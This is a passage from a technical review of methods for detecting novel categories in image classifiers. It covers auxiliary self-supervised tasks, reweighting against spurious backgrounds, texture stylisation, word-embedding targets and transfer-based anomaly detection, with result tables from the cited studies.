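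The error rate fell by a fifth on CIFAR-10, from 3.97% to 3.17%, and by 29% on STL-10. Generalisation and the detection of novel categories therefore improved together, as predicted, but better training in general could also explain this. The rotation task gave the shared layers updates that the classification-only networks did not get. A useful control would have been an auxiliary task that requires no knowledge of objects, such as identifying which of four colour tints an image has.

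The gains on the five groups of related ImageNet categories were much smaller, at 0.1 to 1.7 points. The gain was larger than the sum of the two averages' standard deviations only for snakes. Of the 43 withheld categories, 15 became harder to detect. The changes ranged from a fall of 4.8 points for the bluetick, a hound, to a rise of 7.8 points for the black widow, though some of this spread must be noise.

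Adding rotation prediction may not help to distinguish species that look very alike. Among the spiders, average precision rose from 19.45% to 24.27% for tarantulas and from 29.24% to 37.08% for black widows, but fell slightly for the barn spider, the garden spider and *Argiope aurantia*, the three that look most alike. Rotation prediction may teach a network the general arrangement of an animal's parts, which closely related species share. Telling these three apart probably depends more on markings, and a network can predict orientation without learning them in detail.

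### Contrastive predictive coding

Ahmed and Courville repeated the ImageNet experiments with another auxiliary task, contrastive predictive coding (CPC). The network encodes small patches of a picture separately, then uses the encodings of the upper patches to predict those of the patches below. For example, it might use the encodings of a dog's head and back to predict the encoding of a patch that contains legs.

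A network could make perfect predictions by giving every patch the same encoding. CPC prevents this by requiring the prediction to match the correct encoding better than it matches the encodings of other patches:

loss = −log( exp(s⁺) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the prediction and the correct encoding, and the sum covers the correct encoding and all the wrong ones. This is the softmax loss again, with patches in place of categories.

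CPC needs much more computation than rotation prediction, so Ahmed and Courville used a lighter network, which lowered the baseline results. The table again gives averages with MSP.

| Group | AP, classification only | AP, with CPC | Accuracy, classification only | Accuracy, with CPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 20.84% | 21.43% | 83.12% | 84.16% |
| Cars | 19.86% | 22.21% | 75.42% | 78.88% |
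| Colubrid snakes | 18.20% | 18.78% | 66.15% | 68.02% |
| Spiders | 22.03% | 22.28% | 66.65% | 68.67% |
| Fungi | 39.19% | 42.08% | 87.05% | 88.91% |

CPC helped most with cars and fungi, while rotation prediction had barely helped with cars. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.5 points in every group, but detection did not improve proportionally. For spiders, CPC raised accuracy by 2.0 points and average precision by only 0.25, whereas rotation prediction had raised accuracy by 0.3 and average precision by 1.7. With so few groups and such small differences, this is only weak evidence that better accuracy does not directly lead to better detection. Eleven of the 43 categories became harder to detect, including the barn spider, whose score fell from 25.39% to 20.60%.

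### Whether the features became more semantic

Ahmed and Courville relied on earlier linear-probe results for the auxiliary tasks and did not measure the features of their own classifiers. Their remarks on CPC do not fit this reasoning well. They took the wrong encodings only from patches of the same picture, because patches from other pictures would have made the task trivial. They found that this version of CPC, used on its own, made the categories less linearly separable than the usual version does. This version was therefore less semantic by their own standard, but it still improved detection.

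Cue-conflict tests of other self-supervised networks have had mixed results. In Hermann and colleagues' study, rotation training alone made a ResNet-50 worse at recognising textures but not much better at recognising shapes. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found a strong texture bias in most of the self-supervised networks it tested. The bias was weaker in SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, but SimCLR networks still followed texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of decisions. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) also reports heavy texture bias, though all but one of its self-supervised methods produced less bias than ordinary training.

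The result depends on the method and the test pictures. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded the background texture out of the cue-conflict pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, another self-supervised method, had the highest shape bias at every stage, reaching nearly 100% on a white background. A ResNet-50 trained on labels reached only a slight preference for shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture cue contains recognisable outlines from the texture category, which is a further reason for caution.

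Most of these networks learned from self-supervision alone. Ahmed and Courville's classifiers also learned from category labels, which may have preserved much of the usual reliance on texture. The hypothesis's first claim, that adding self-supervised tasks makes the features more semantic, is therefore untested for these classifiers.

### Using the auxiliary task in the novelty score

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with rotation prediction, but they kept the rotation layer for detection. They rotated each test picture to all four orientations and added the layer's average loss to a score based on the classifier's confidence. A picture therefore received a higher novelty score if the network predicted its rotations poorly.

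Across eight sets of novel pictures, rotation prediction raised the average AUROC from 91.4% with MSP to 96.2%. The gain was largest for textures (87.9% to 97.4%) and house numbers (91.9% to 98.9%). For CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of objects look most like those in CIFAR-10, AUROC rose 3.7 points (87.2% to 90.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues also report that, at a threshold that catches 95% of the novel pictures, rotation prediction reduced the share of known pictures falsely flagged as novel from 25.7% to 2.7% for house numbers, but only from 45.9% to 44.9% for CIFAR-100.

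The comparison changed both the training and the score, so it does not show how much the features improved. Many textures have no top or bottom, so the rotation layer would do badly on them even if the features were no more semantic than before. The same score might also flag a familiar object photographed from above.

Hendrycks and colleagues give more direct evidence on generalisation. Accuracy on pictures with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, with a small loss only on pictures with compression artefacts. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 94.7% to 95.5%, which they describe as essentially unchanged. Ahmed and Courville counted a rise of the same size on CIFAR-10 as an improvement in generalisation. The corrupted pictures are the better test because they involve covariate shift.

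Hendrycks and colleagues also trained detectors on a single category. A network that predicted rotations and small shifts in position reached an average AUROC of 90.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% for one trained to separate the category from a large collection of other photographs. Ahmed and Courville advise against such tests because practical systems that model one category usually look for subtle variations of the same object, not for other kinds of object.

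### Contrastive training on shifted pictures

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) builds a detector on SimCLR. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, flipping and changing colours. It then trains the features of the two copies to be similar to each other and different from those of other pictures, using a loss of the same form as CPC's.

SimCLR was known to perform worse when rotation was added as another way of making matching copies. CSI instead treats a rotated copy as a different picture and trains the network to push its features away from those of the original. It also trains the network to predict the rotation. The basic score for a test picture is the length of its feature vector multiplied by its cosine similarity to the nearest training picture. The full score adds results for rotated copies and the output of the layer that predicts rotation.

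With one CIFAR-10 category known and the other nine novel, plain SimCLR had an average AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as matches lowered this to 76.5%, which fits Ahmed and Courville's decision not to train their classifier to ignore rotation. CSI reached 94.3% with its more elaborate score and 91.3% with the basic one, so about half of its advantage over SimCLR came from training and the rest from the score.

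Tack and colleagues then used a linear probe to test the features of SimCLR and CSI networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels. The probe's accuracy was 90.48% for SimCLR and 90.19% for CSI, so the categories were no easier to separate with CSI's features, although CSI was much better at detecting novel categories. The detection comparison used different networks, each trained on a single category. Still, the results suggest that linear separability, which Ahmed and Courville relied on, is a poor guide to which features help detect novelty.

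A version of CSI that uses category labels is closer to the 2019 experiment, because its score is ordinary MSP. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, AUROC was 85.8% with ordinary training, 88.6% with contrastive training on labels and 90.5% with CSI. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 93.0% to 93.8% to 94.8%.

The two improvements are easier to distinguish in the results for 30 ImageNet categories. Contrastive training on labels raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.9% but lowered AUROC on five of eight sets of novel pictures. Adding the rotations left accuracy almost the same, at 97.0%, and raised AUROC on all eight sets, including from 86.3% to 93.4% for photographs of birds. Tack and colleagues ran each of these methods only once. The novel pictures came from other datasets, so the detector may have responded partly to their appearance.

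They found a clear case of such a response in two older test sets, where faulty resizing had left traces in the novel images. A detector based on rotation prediction, trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, had an AUROC of 89.2% on the faulty LSUN scenes and 77.7% on correctly resized ones. CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3%.

The best transformation also depends on the data. When both the known and the novel pictures were textures, treating rotated copies as different made detection worse than it was with plain SimCLR, because turning a texture hardly changes it. Adding random noise instead of rotating the pictures worked better. A self-supervised task therefore includes an assumption about which changes matter, so it has to suit the known categories.

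### Filling in hidden parts of a picture

Masked-image modelling hides patches of an image and trains a network to reconstruct them. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) argues that this helps the network learn the distribution of the known data. It claims the best results of its time in several settings, including tests with novel images close to the known ones. *MOODv2* (2024) compares the method with newer pretraining methods and reports that a well-pretrained network needs no further training on each set of known categories.

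This is weaker evidence for the 2019 hypothesis than it may seem. The networks are trained on reconstruction before the detection task, not alongside classification, so the comparison is between different pretrained networks rather than one classifier with and without an extra loss. As in Garrepalli's experiment, reconstruction also rewards learning about the background, such as the grass behind a dog.

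The pretraining data may also include the supposedly novel categories. *MOODv2* avoids this by adding datasets of unnatural images to its tests. These cannot overlap with the training images, but they look so different from photographs that a detector could succeed by responding to appearance.

### When only the category changes

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that self-supervision without labels must fail in some cases. Their proof applies the earlier argument about compressed features to a self-supervised task instead of labels. Suppose a picture consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, the task requires only x₁, and the category depends only on x₂. The compressed features then contain no information about the category, so no score computed from them can separate known categories from novel ones, whichever categories are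 known.

One example is a SimCLR network used to detect unfamiliar facial expressions. A map of the regions that influenced its features showed no strong response at the eyebrows or mouth, although these largely define an expression. A network can match two copies of a face by other features, such as the hair.

To detect this problem, they designed a test that randomly splits the categories of one dataset into known and novel ones, much as a hold-out-class test does. They report that existing detectors trained without labels fail this test under the conditions the theory describes, although these detectors do well on standard benchmarks, where the novel pictures come from other datasets.

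The theorem does not apply directly to a classifier with an auxiliary task, because the labels also shape its features, but it limits what the auxiliary task can add. If a spider's markings are unrelated to its orientation, rotation prediction does not train the network to detect them. This matches Ahmed and Courville's results, where the gains were large for cats and frogs but absent for three similar spiders.

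Larger and better controlled tests have not shown that the CIFAR-10 gain carries over. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet, using NINCO and the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark for the difficult novel categories, and found no method that was best on every dataset. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) offers a test drawn from within ImageNet's own validation set, which should reduce differences in source and would suit a repeat of the 2019 comparison. Until someone repeats it on such data, the most relevant evidence is Ahmed and Courville's own ImageNet experiments, in which the auxiliary tasks raised average precision by 0.1 to 2.9 points.

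## Training classifiers to ignore backgrounds and textures

An auxiliary task may add useful features to a network, but it does not remove the shortcuts in the training pictures. Researchers can test the 2019 hypothesis more directly by controlling how well one nuisance feature predicts the category during training and measuring the effect on detection and generalisation. Backgrounds are convenient for this because researchers can paste an object onto any scene.

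### Varying how well the background predicts the bird

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds using Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of birds on land and water scenes. They call the bird's properties (semantic features) "invariant features", because these relate to the label in the same way in every scene, and the scene's properties (nuisance features) "environmental features". They prepared three training sets, in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds of each kind appeared on the matching background. At 50%, the background does not indicate which kind of bird is shown.

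They also distinguished novel pictures with a familiar background but no known object, such as a boat on water, from those with neither, such as a cat indoors. They took the first kind from land and water scenes in the Places dataset, and the second from two other scene datasets and images of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score, averaged over four training runs, and the accuracy on known birds.

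| Birds on matching background | Land and water scenes | iSUN scenes | LSUN scenes | House numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.5% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 84.6% | 93.3% | 94.7% |

Detection got worse as the correlation strengthened, and pictures with familiar backgrounds were the hardest to detect at every level. But the decline was uneven. For familiar backgrounds, almost all of it came as the correlation rose from 50% to 70%, and the standard deviations between runs were 4 to 8 points.

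The classifier labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. This confirms that it used the background but does not show how heavily, because even a slight reliance can decide the label when there is no bird in the picture.

A version with handwritten digits gives clearer evidence about cause, because Ming and colleagues changed only how well colour predicted the digit. The known categories were 0 and 1, printed on coloured backgrounds, and the novel pictures showed other digits on the same colours. As the share of digits on their usual colours rose from 50% to 90%, AUROC fell from 98.3% to 86.7%. Accuracy on the known digits stayed between 99.97% and 99.99%, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the fall in detection. The result directly supports the claim that reliance on a nuisance feature harms detection.

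The novel pictures in Waterbirds are a weaker test of the hypothesis because they contain no object. Noticing that a bird is missing is a different task from noticing that an animal belongs to an unknown species. A third dataset has a similar weakness, because the classifier sorts photographs of faces by whether the hair is grey, and the "novel" pictures show bald men.

### How a background produces unlimited confidence

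Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier which gives weight to the background can be arbitrarily confident about a picture with no known object in it. In their model, semantic and background features both follow Gaussian distributions whose means depend on the category. Let u be the strength of the background features that the classifier uses, and 2β their weight. If the two categories are equally common and the novel object's own features favour neither of them, then

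p(waterbird) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βu))

The classifier reaches confidence c when the background strength is u = log(c / (1 − c)) / (2β). With β = 1, a strength of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. If the classifier gives the background no weight, the probability is 0.5 for every scene, as it was for the tent in the earlier model of cars and trucks.

One remedy is to collect pictures from several places and keep only the features that have the same optimal weight in all of them. But according to the theorem, if there are no more places than background features, and the places' average backgrounds are linearly independent, some combination of background features also has the same optimal weight everywhere. By this standard, that combination is as reliable as the bird's shape, and using it lowers the training loss. The theorem proves that misleading pictures exist but does not establish how often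 a camera would take one.

### Reweighting the training pictures

Zhang and Ranganath (2023) based a method on this diagnosis in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that MSP misses novel objects on familiar backgrounds when the classifier's output depends mainly on the background, because the output is then the same as for a known object. The Mahalanobis distance fails because it depends on every feature, so background information can make a novel object look partly familiar whether or not the classifier relies on that information.

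The first part of their method gives each training picture a weight that breaks the link between the category y and the nuisance z:

weight = p(y) / p(y|z)

Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, 500 of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and 90% of each kind are on the matching background. Of the 500 pictures with a water background, 450 show waterbirds, so p(waterbird | water) is 0.9 and each of those 450 pictures gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9. The other 50 show landbirds, and each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weights for pictures with a land background are the same, with the two kinds of bird swapped.

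| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 450 × 5/9 = 250 | 50 × 5 = 250 |
| Landbirds | 50 × 5 = 250 | 450 × 5/9 = 250 |

Half the weight of each background now belongs to each kind of bird, so the background no longer predicts the category. For a classifier with the logit a·s + b·n, where s is the bird's shape and n the background, the average loss becomes

½ log(1 + exp(−a − b)) + ½ log(1 + exp(−a + b))

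This is smallest at b = 0 for any value of a. Training therefore favours ignoring the background, which it did not do when every truck stood on a building site. But the method needs at least a few exceptions, because if no landbird appeared on water, that cell of the table would be empty and no weight could fill it. Even here, 100 pictures out of 1,000 carry half the total weight, so the classifier depends heavily on a small sample.

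When 70% of birds were on the matching background, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score on bird-free scenes from 82.1% to 86.9%. This is close to the 88.5% that Ming and colleagues obtained by training on pictures with no correlation between bird and background, though the comparison is rough because results on Waterbirds vary with the random seed used to generate the pictures. Reweighting also improved generalisation, measured by accuracy on birds whose relation to the background had changed. Detection of novel pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds stayed the same or improved.

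### Removing the background from the features

Reweighting changes what the classifier relies on, but its features may still contain information about the background, which matters for distance scores. Zhang and Ranganath therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = weighted classification loss + λ × I(z; f(x), y)

I is the mutual information between the background and the pair of features and label, and is zero only if the pair carries no information about the background. To estimate it, they trained an additional network, the critic, to predict the background from the features and label, and updated the critic after every step of the main training. The penalty grows as the critic's predictions improve.

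The critic receives the label because some features reveal the background only in combination with it. For example, a feature that equals 1 when bird and background match and −1 when they do not carries no information about the background on its own, because on each background, half of the reweighted pictures match. If the label is known to be "waterbird", the same feature identifies the background. The penalty must apply to the reweighted pictures rather than the original ones. In the originals, almost anything that identifies a waterbird also predicts water, so removing information about the background would also remove information about the bird.

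*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) introduced the combination of reweighting and an independence condition as nuisance-randomised distillation (NURD). The paper developed NURD only for generalisation. NURD outperformed ordinary training on synthetic and real data, but it still performed too poorly on a medical task for clinical use.

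The combination generally improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance, but not on coloured digits, where the digit only partly determined the label. On faces with a 90% correlation, its results varied too much to establish an improvement. Reweighting alone did not consistently help the Mahalanobis distance, and adding the penalty did not consistently help MSP, so the training had to suit the score. "More semantic features" can evidently mean either a classifier that ignores the background or features that omit it, and different scores benefit from each. Zhang and Ranganath also found that the penalty reduced the background information in the features without eliminating it, so their experiments may understate what full removal would achieve.

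### Why domain-generalisation algorithms did not help

Ming and colleagues had already tried five algorithms from domain generalisation, a field that trains classifiers to work in new environments. On Waterbirds with a 70% correlation, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 81.0% and the algorithms gave between 81.1% and 82.9%, well within the variation between runs. Results on faces were similar. Zhang and Ranganath argue that the algorithms had not made the classifiers ignore the background. If so, these results do not show whether using less background information improves detection.

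Invariant risk minimisation, for example, looks for features that let the same final layer be optimal in every environment. Ming and colleagues used the water pictures as one environment and the land pictures as the other. In the worked example above, nine out of ten water pictures show a waterbird, so the best classifier for that environment raises the probability of "waterbird" for every picture. The best classifier for land pictures does the opposite. A single network that recognises the background can do both, so it meets the algorithm's requirement while still using the shortcut. To rule out the shortcut, the algorithm would need environments that differ in how strongly the background is linked to the bird.

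Domain-adversarial training removes all information about the environment from the features. It can discard semantic features too, because it uses the original pictures, where the bird and the background are correlated. A variant that removes environment information within each category is less drastic, but Zhang and Ranganath show that it can still produce a less robust classifier than reweighting.

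Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of the group of pictures with the highest loss. If the groups are all the water pictures and all the land pictures, the nine-to-one mix within each group stays the same. Even with better groups, the algorithm stops improving the other groups once the worst one cannot improve further, but a novelty score needs high confidence on every kind of known picture.

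### When nobody has labelled the background

Reweighting requires someone to identify the nuisance in advance. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. For any learning algorithm that receives only images and labels, there is a set of related tasks on which a robust classifier would always reach 90% accuracy, but the algorithm's classifier does no better than chance on at least one. The proof constructs two settings that produce identical training data. The semantic features in one are nuisances in the other, so no algorithm can tell from the data which features to keep.

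Rough knowledge of the background can be enough, however. Zhang and Ranganath obtained similar results on Waterbirds when they replaced the background labels with the outer border of each picture, assuming that the bird is in the middle. Puli and colleagues instead deliberately damage the semantic features, for instance by shuffling patches of the picture. A classifier that can still identify the category must be using the features that remain, and its predictions can replace p(y|z) in the weights. In their experiments, this improved generalisation on Waterbirds and chest X-rays. But shuffled patches also preserve fur and feathers, so the method would treat a leopard's coat pattern as a nuisance.

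Other methods replace knowledge of the nuisance with an assumption about how it shows itself. Two years after proposing the hypothesis, Ahmed and Courville took this approach with two new co-authors. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, assume that a network learns the easy nuisance feature early in training. They train a network briefly, then use a second one to divide each category into a majority that fits the shortcut and a minority that does not. The main training adds a penalty for each category,

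penalty = λ × KL(Q, P)

where P and Q are the average class probabilities for the majority and the minority, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from P. A classifier that relies on the shortcut treats the two groups differently and incurs the penalty.

This study does test novelty detection, in an experiment with coloured digits. Each of nine known digits had its own main colour, which appeared in 80% of its training pictures. The other 20% had colours that were not the main colour of any digit. The novel pictures showed a withheld tenth digit in one of the nine main colours. The table gives accuracy on the known digits under three conditions and, for detecting the withheld digit, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision.

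| Training | Accuracy, usual colours | Accuracy, unseen colours | Accuracy, swapped colours | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.60% | 53.26% | 38.72% | 7.70% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 99.47% | 63.24% | 55.19% | 11.54% |
| Lower weight for the majority | 98.51% | 75.01% | 84.85% | 28.60% |
| Group robust optimisation | 89.47% | 70.53% | 79.17% | 35.15% |
| Matched feature distributions | 99.40% | 97.17% | 97.86% | 78.32% |
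| Group-invariant predictions | 99.05% | 98.58% | 98.48% | 89.42% |

The ordinary classifier did worse than chance, which is about 10% when one digit in ten is withheld. It tended to be more confident about the novel digit in a familiar colour than about the known digits. Group-invariant training almost solved both problems but slightly lowered accuracy on the ordinary test. This is the clearest example of the pattern the hypothesis predicts, with large gains in generalisation and detection and none in ordinary accuracy.

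Lowering the weight of the majority had much less effect. The minority pictures never reused the main colours, so a colour such as red still belonged to a single digit, and reweighting could not supply the missing combinations of digit and colour. When Ahmed and colleagues instead gave the minority digits one another's main colours, ordinary training reached 97.56% accuracy on swapped colours. Its detection score was only 46.59%, compared with 78.32% for matching feature distributions, which had almost the same accuracy on swapped colours. Learning to recognise known digits in misleading colours therefore did not guarantee good detection.

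Ahmed and colleagues also pasted photographed objects onto plain colours and scenes, again with nine known categories and one withheld. They report better generalisation and detection on these sets too. The automatic division into groups was less accurate with realistic backgrounds, matching the true groups for 80% of the objects on scenes, compared with 97% of the digits.

### Refining the score instead of the classifier

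SPROD, which Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also needs no background labels, but it leaves the network unchanged. It works in three stages:

1. For each category, SPROD averages the features of the training pictures, scaled to unit length, to get a prototype.
2. It assigns every training picture to the nearest prototype. Pictures that end up in the wrong category probably share a nuisance feature with it, so they get a separate prototype for each wrong category.
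3. It reassigns the pictures within each category to the nearest of that category's prototypes and recalculates the averages.

The novelty score is the distance to the nearest prototype.

A simplified example without the scaling shows why this can help. Suppose a waterbird on water has features (1, 2), where the first number describes the bird and the second the background, and a waterbird on land has (1, −2). If 90% of waterbirds are on water, their average, used as the prototype, is (1, 1.6), and the corresponding landbird prototype is (−1, −1.6). The waterbird on land is closest to the landbird prototype, at a distance of 2.04. An empty water scene at (0, 2) is only 1.08 from the waterbird prototype, so it looks more familiar than the waterbird on land. The misassigned waterbirds then get their own prototype at (1, −2). Every known bird is now at distance 0 from a prototype, and the empty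 scene is at distance 1.

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five benchmarks, using a ResNet-50 that had not been trained further on the known categories. The table gives AUROC for SPROD, MSP, the Mahalanobis distance, and KNN, which is based on the distance to the nearest training pictures.

| Benchmark | Known categories | MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
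| Waterbirds | 2 | 62.3% | 90.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 2 | 46.0% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 38.5% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 24 | 79.7% | 62.9% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 100 | 83.1% | 58.4% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Average | | 61.9% | 72.2% | 80.3% | 85.0% |

SPROD scored 4.7 points higher on average than KNN, the next best method, but the gains were uneven. On Waterbirds, Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet, the best competing score on each was within 0.2 points of SPROD's. The larger gains were on faces and UrbanCars, which have two categories each.

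Animals MetaCoCo is the most relevant benchmark for the 2019 hypothesis. It contains real photographs of 26 kinds of animal on eight types of background, with two kinds withheld at a time. The other benchmarks mostly test pictures in which the known object is missing, such as a bird feeder without a bird. SPROD beat MSP by only 2.4 points on Animals MetaCoCo, compared with 36.5 on Waterbirds. Much of the harm from backgrounds, and much of the improvement from correcting for them, may therefore depend on having two categories and a background deliberately tied to them.

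Training the ResNet-50 further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. SPROD benefits from features the network had already learned from other data, so its results do not show that training on the known categories can produce such features.

### Replacing texture with paint

Texture is harder to manipulate than background because a cat cannot be photographed with an elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used style transfer to replace the texture in each ImageNet training picture with the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The shape mostly survives, but the texture no longer indicates the category. To check this, they trained and tested the BagNet with 9-pixel patches on stylised pictures, and its top-five accuracy dropped from 70.0% to 10.0%.

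Training a ResNet-50 on the stylised pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The resulting network also outperformed one trained on ordinary pictures when images had noise, altered contrast or most other distortions, but not when they were blurred. The table gives Geirhos and colleagues' results for ordinary ImageNet pictures and for object detection in PASCAL VOC photographs, which means locating known objects rather than recognising novel ones.

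| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 70.7% |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 70.6% |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.72% | 75.1% |

The last network did best, but it may not have kept its shape bias. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that a network trained on stylised pictures went back to relying on texture after further training on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and then followed texture in 79.7% of its decisions. The gains in the last row could therefore come from more varied training pictures rather than from a preference for shape.

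Later work on generalisation is divided. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) found that stylised training raised both shape bias and accuracy in new visual domains, and hardly reduced the network's ability to recognise textures. Hermann and colleagues found that networks with a stronger preference for shape did better on sketches and stylised pictures, but were often somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

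Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories with each of 39 image alterations. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures but fell on pictures with noise and blur. The first trend is partly built in, because that group of test pictures includes the cue-conflict pictures, for which the shape answer counts as correct. Some alterations, such as stretching the picture unevenly, improved accuracy on both clean and altered pictures. But the altered copies doubled the training set, and all the networks made the same number of passes through their data, so the baseline without alterations had half as much training.

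All of these studies measured performance on known categories. No published study appears to have measured the detection of novel categories after training on stylised pictures, so texture, the feature in Ahmed and Courville's own furry-animal example, seems not to have been tested in the way backgrounds have. A simple test would be to withhold each category in turn, train one classifier on ordinary pictures and another on stylised ones, and compare their detection scores.

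The effect of stylised training is not obvious in advance. It might stop a classifier from mistaking a new furry animal for a known one, but it would also remove the coat patterns that separate dog breeds. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* also gives reason for doubt. It reports that networks trained on texture-distorted pictures relied more on shape but had more generic features, and that returning to ordinary pictures increased the number of units that responded to objects and their parts.

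## Learning from larger data, language and human similarity judgements

Training a classifier to ignore backgrounds does not teach it to detect properties that all its known categories share, such as wheels. Information about these properties has to come from elsewhere, and researchers have taken it from the meanings of the category names, much larger image collections, and people's judgements of which objects are alike.

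### Word meanings as training targets

The usual training loss depends only on the probability a classifier gives to the correct category. If it gives a cat picture a 70% probability of "cat", the loss is the same whether the other 30% goes to "dog" or to "ship". Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018) used word embeddings as the targets instead, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*. A word embedding is a list of numbers learned from text. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, so the target for "cat" is closer to the target for "dog" than to the target for "ship".

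Their network has up to five output branches on top of shared layers. Each branch k produces a vector fᵏ(x) and learns to predict a different embedding eᵏ(y) of the category name y:

loss = Σₖ ½ (1 − cos(eᵏ(y), fᵏ(x)))

The classifier chooses the category with the smallest total distance. The novelty score is −Σₖ ‖fᵏ(x)‖², so a picture with short output vectors counts as novel. The cosine ignores length, so the loss does not directly train the vectors' lengths. Shalev and colleagues based the score on their observation that novel and misclassified pictures tend to produce shorter vectors.

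The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of MSP, using either one ordinary classifier or an ensemble that averages several classifiers. As before, the LSUN images are scenes.

| Known data | Novel data | MSP | MSP, ensemble | Five embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.20% | 98.24% | 99.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.76% | 90.03% | 91.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 74.11% | 79.10% | 87.42% |
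| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.18% | 81.49% | 77.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 78.02% | 79.05% | 76.08% |

The largest gain was on house numbers, which also differ from the known pictures in appearance. In the last two rows, the embeddings did worse than a single ordinary classifier. Shalev and colleagues attribute this to overlapping categories, such as the beds in LSUN's bedrooms. This explanation is doubtful because overlap penalises whichever classifier recognises known objects best, and the network with five embeddings was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the ordinary one (78.23% against 79.14%).

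The evidence that the features became more semantic is also weak. Shalev and colleagues measured how closely each network's answers were related to the correct ones in WordNet. On one measure, relatedness rose from 0.506 to 0.513 for CIFAR-100 and fell from 0.734 to 0.730 for CIFAR-10. Replacing the word embeddings with random vectors would show whether the words' meanings mattered or only the new loss and score did.

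Word embeddings, like ordinary labels, encourage a network to detect a property only if some known categories have it and others lack it. The embeddings of "car" and "truck" may share a component that roughly means "vehicle", but if every training picture shows a car or a truck, the network can output that component as a constant, without detecting wheels.

### Adapting features learned on another task

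A network trained on a broader set of categories may already detect wheels. Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, therefore started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Further training on the known pictures can erase features that those pictures do not require but that a novel object would reveal. To limit this, their method ADIB adds a penalty for moving the weights θ away from their pretrained values θ₀:

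loss = detection loss + α‖θ − θ₀‖²

A lighter version, ADRA, freezes the pretrained weights and learns only a small linear correction for each layer. The detection loss in both methods trains the network to separate known pictures from a large collection of other pictures, a technique called outlier exposure.

Deecke and colleagues tested the methods on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm holding simple objects. One property can change between photographs while the rest stay the same. A small red cone was the normal object. They compared ADIB and ADRA with DSVDD, which learns only from normal pictures, and SAD, which adds outlier exposure. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each change.

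| Change to the red cone | DSVDD | SAD | ADRA | ADIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changed to blue | 11.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shape changed to a cube | 12.3% | 58.1% | 70.5% | 98.6% |
| Size changed to large | 9.9% | 17.7% | 43.8% | 88.1% |

All four methods started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining alone was not enough. DSVDD usually scored the altered objects as more normal than the red cone. Outlier exposure made the colour change easy to detect, because the other pictures included green, white and brown objects, but reliably detecting the changes in shape and size also required the penalty.

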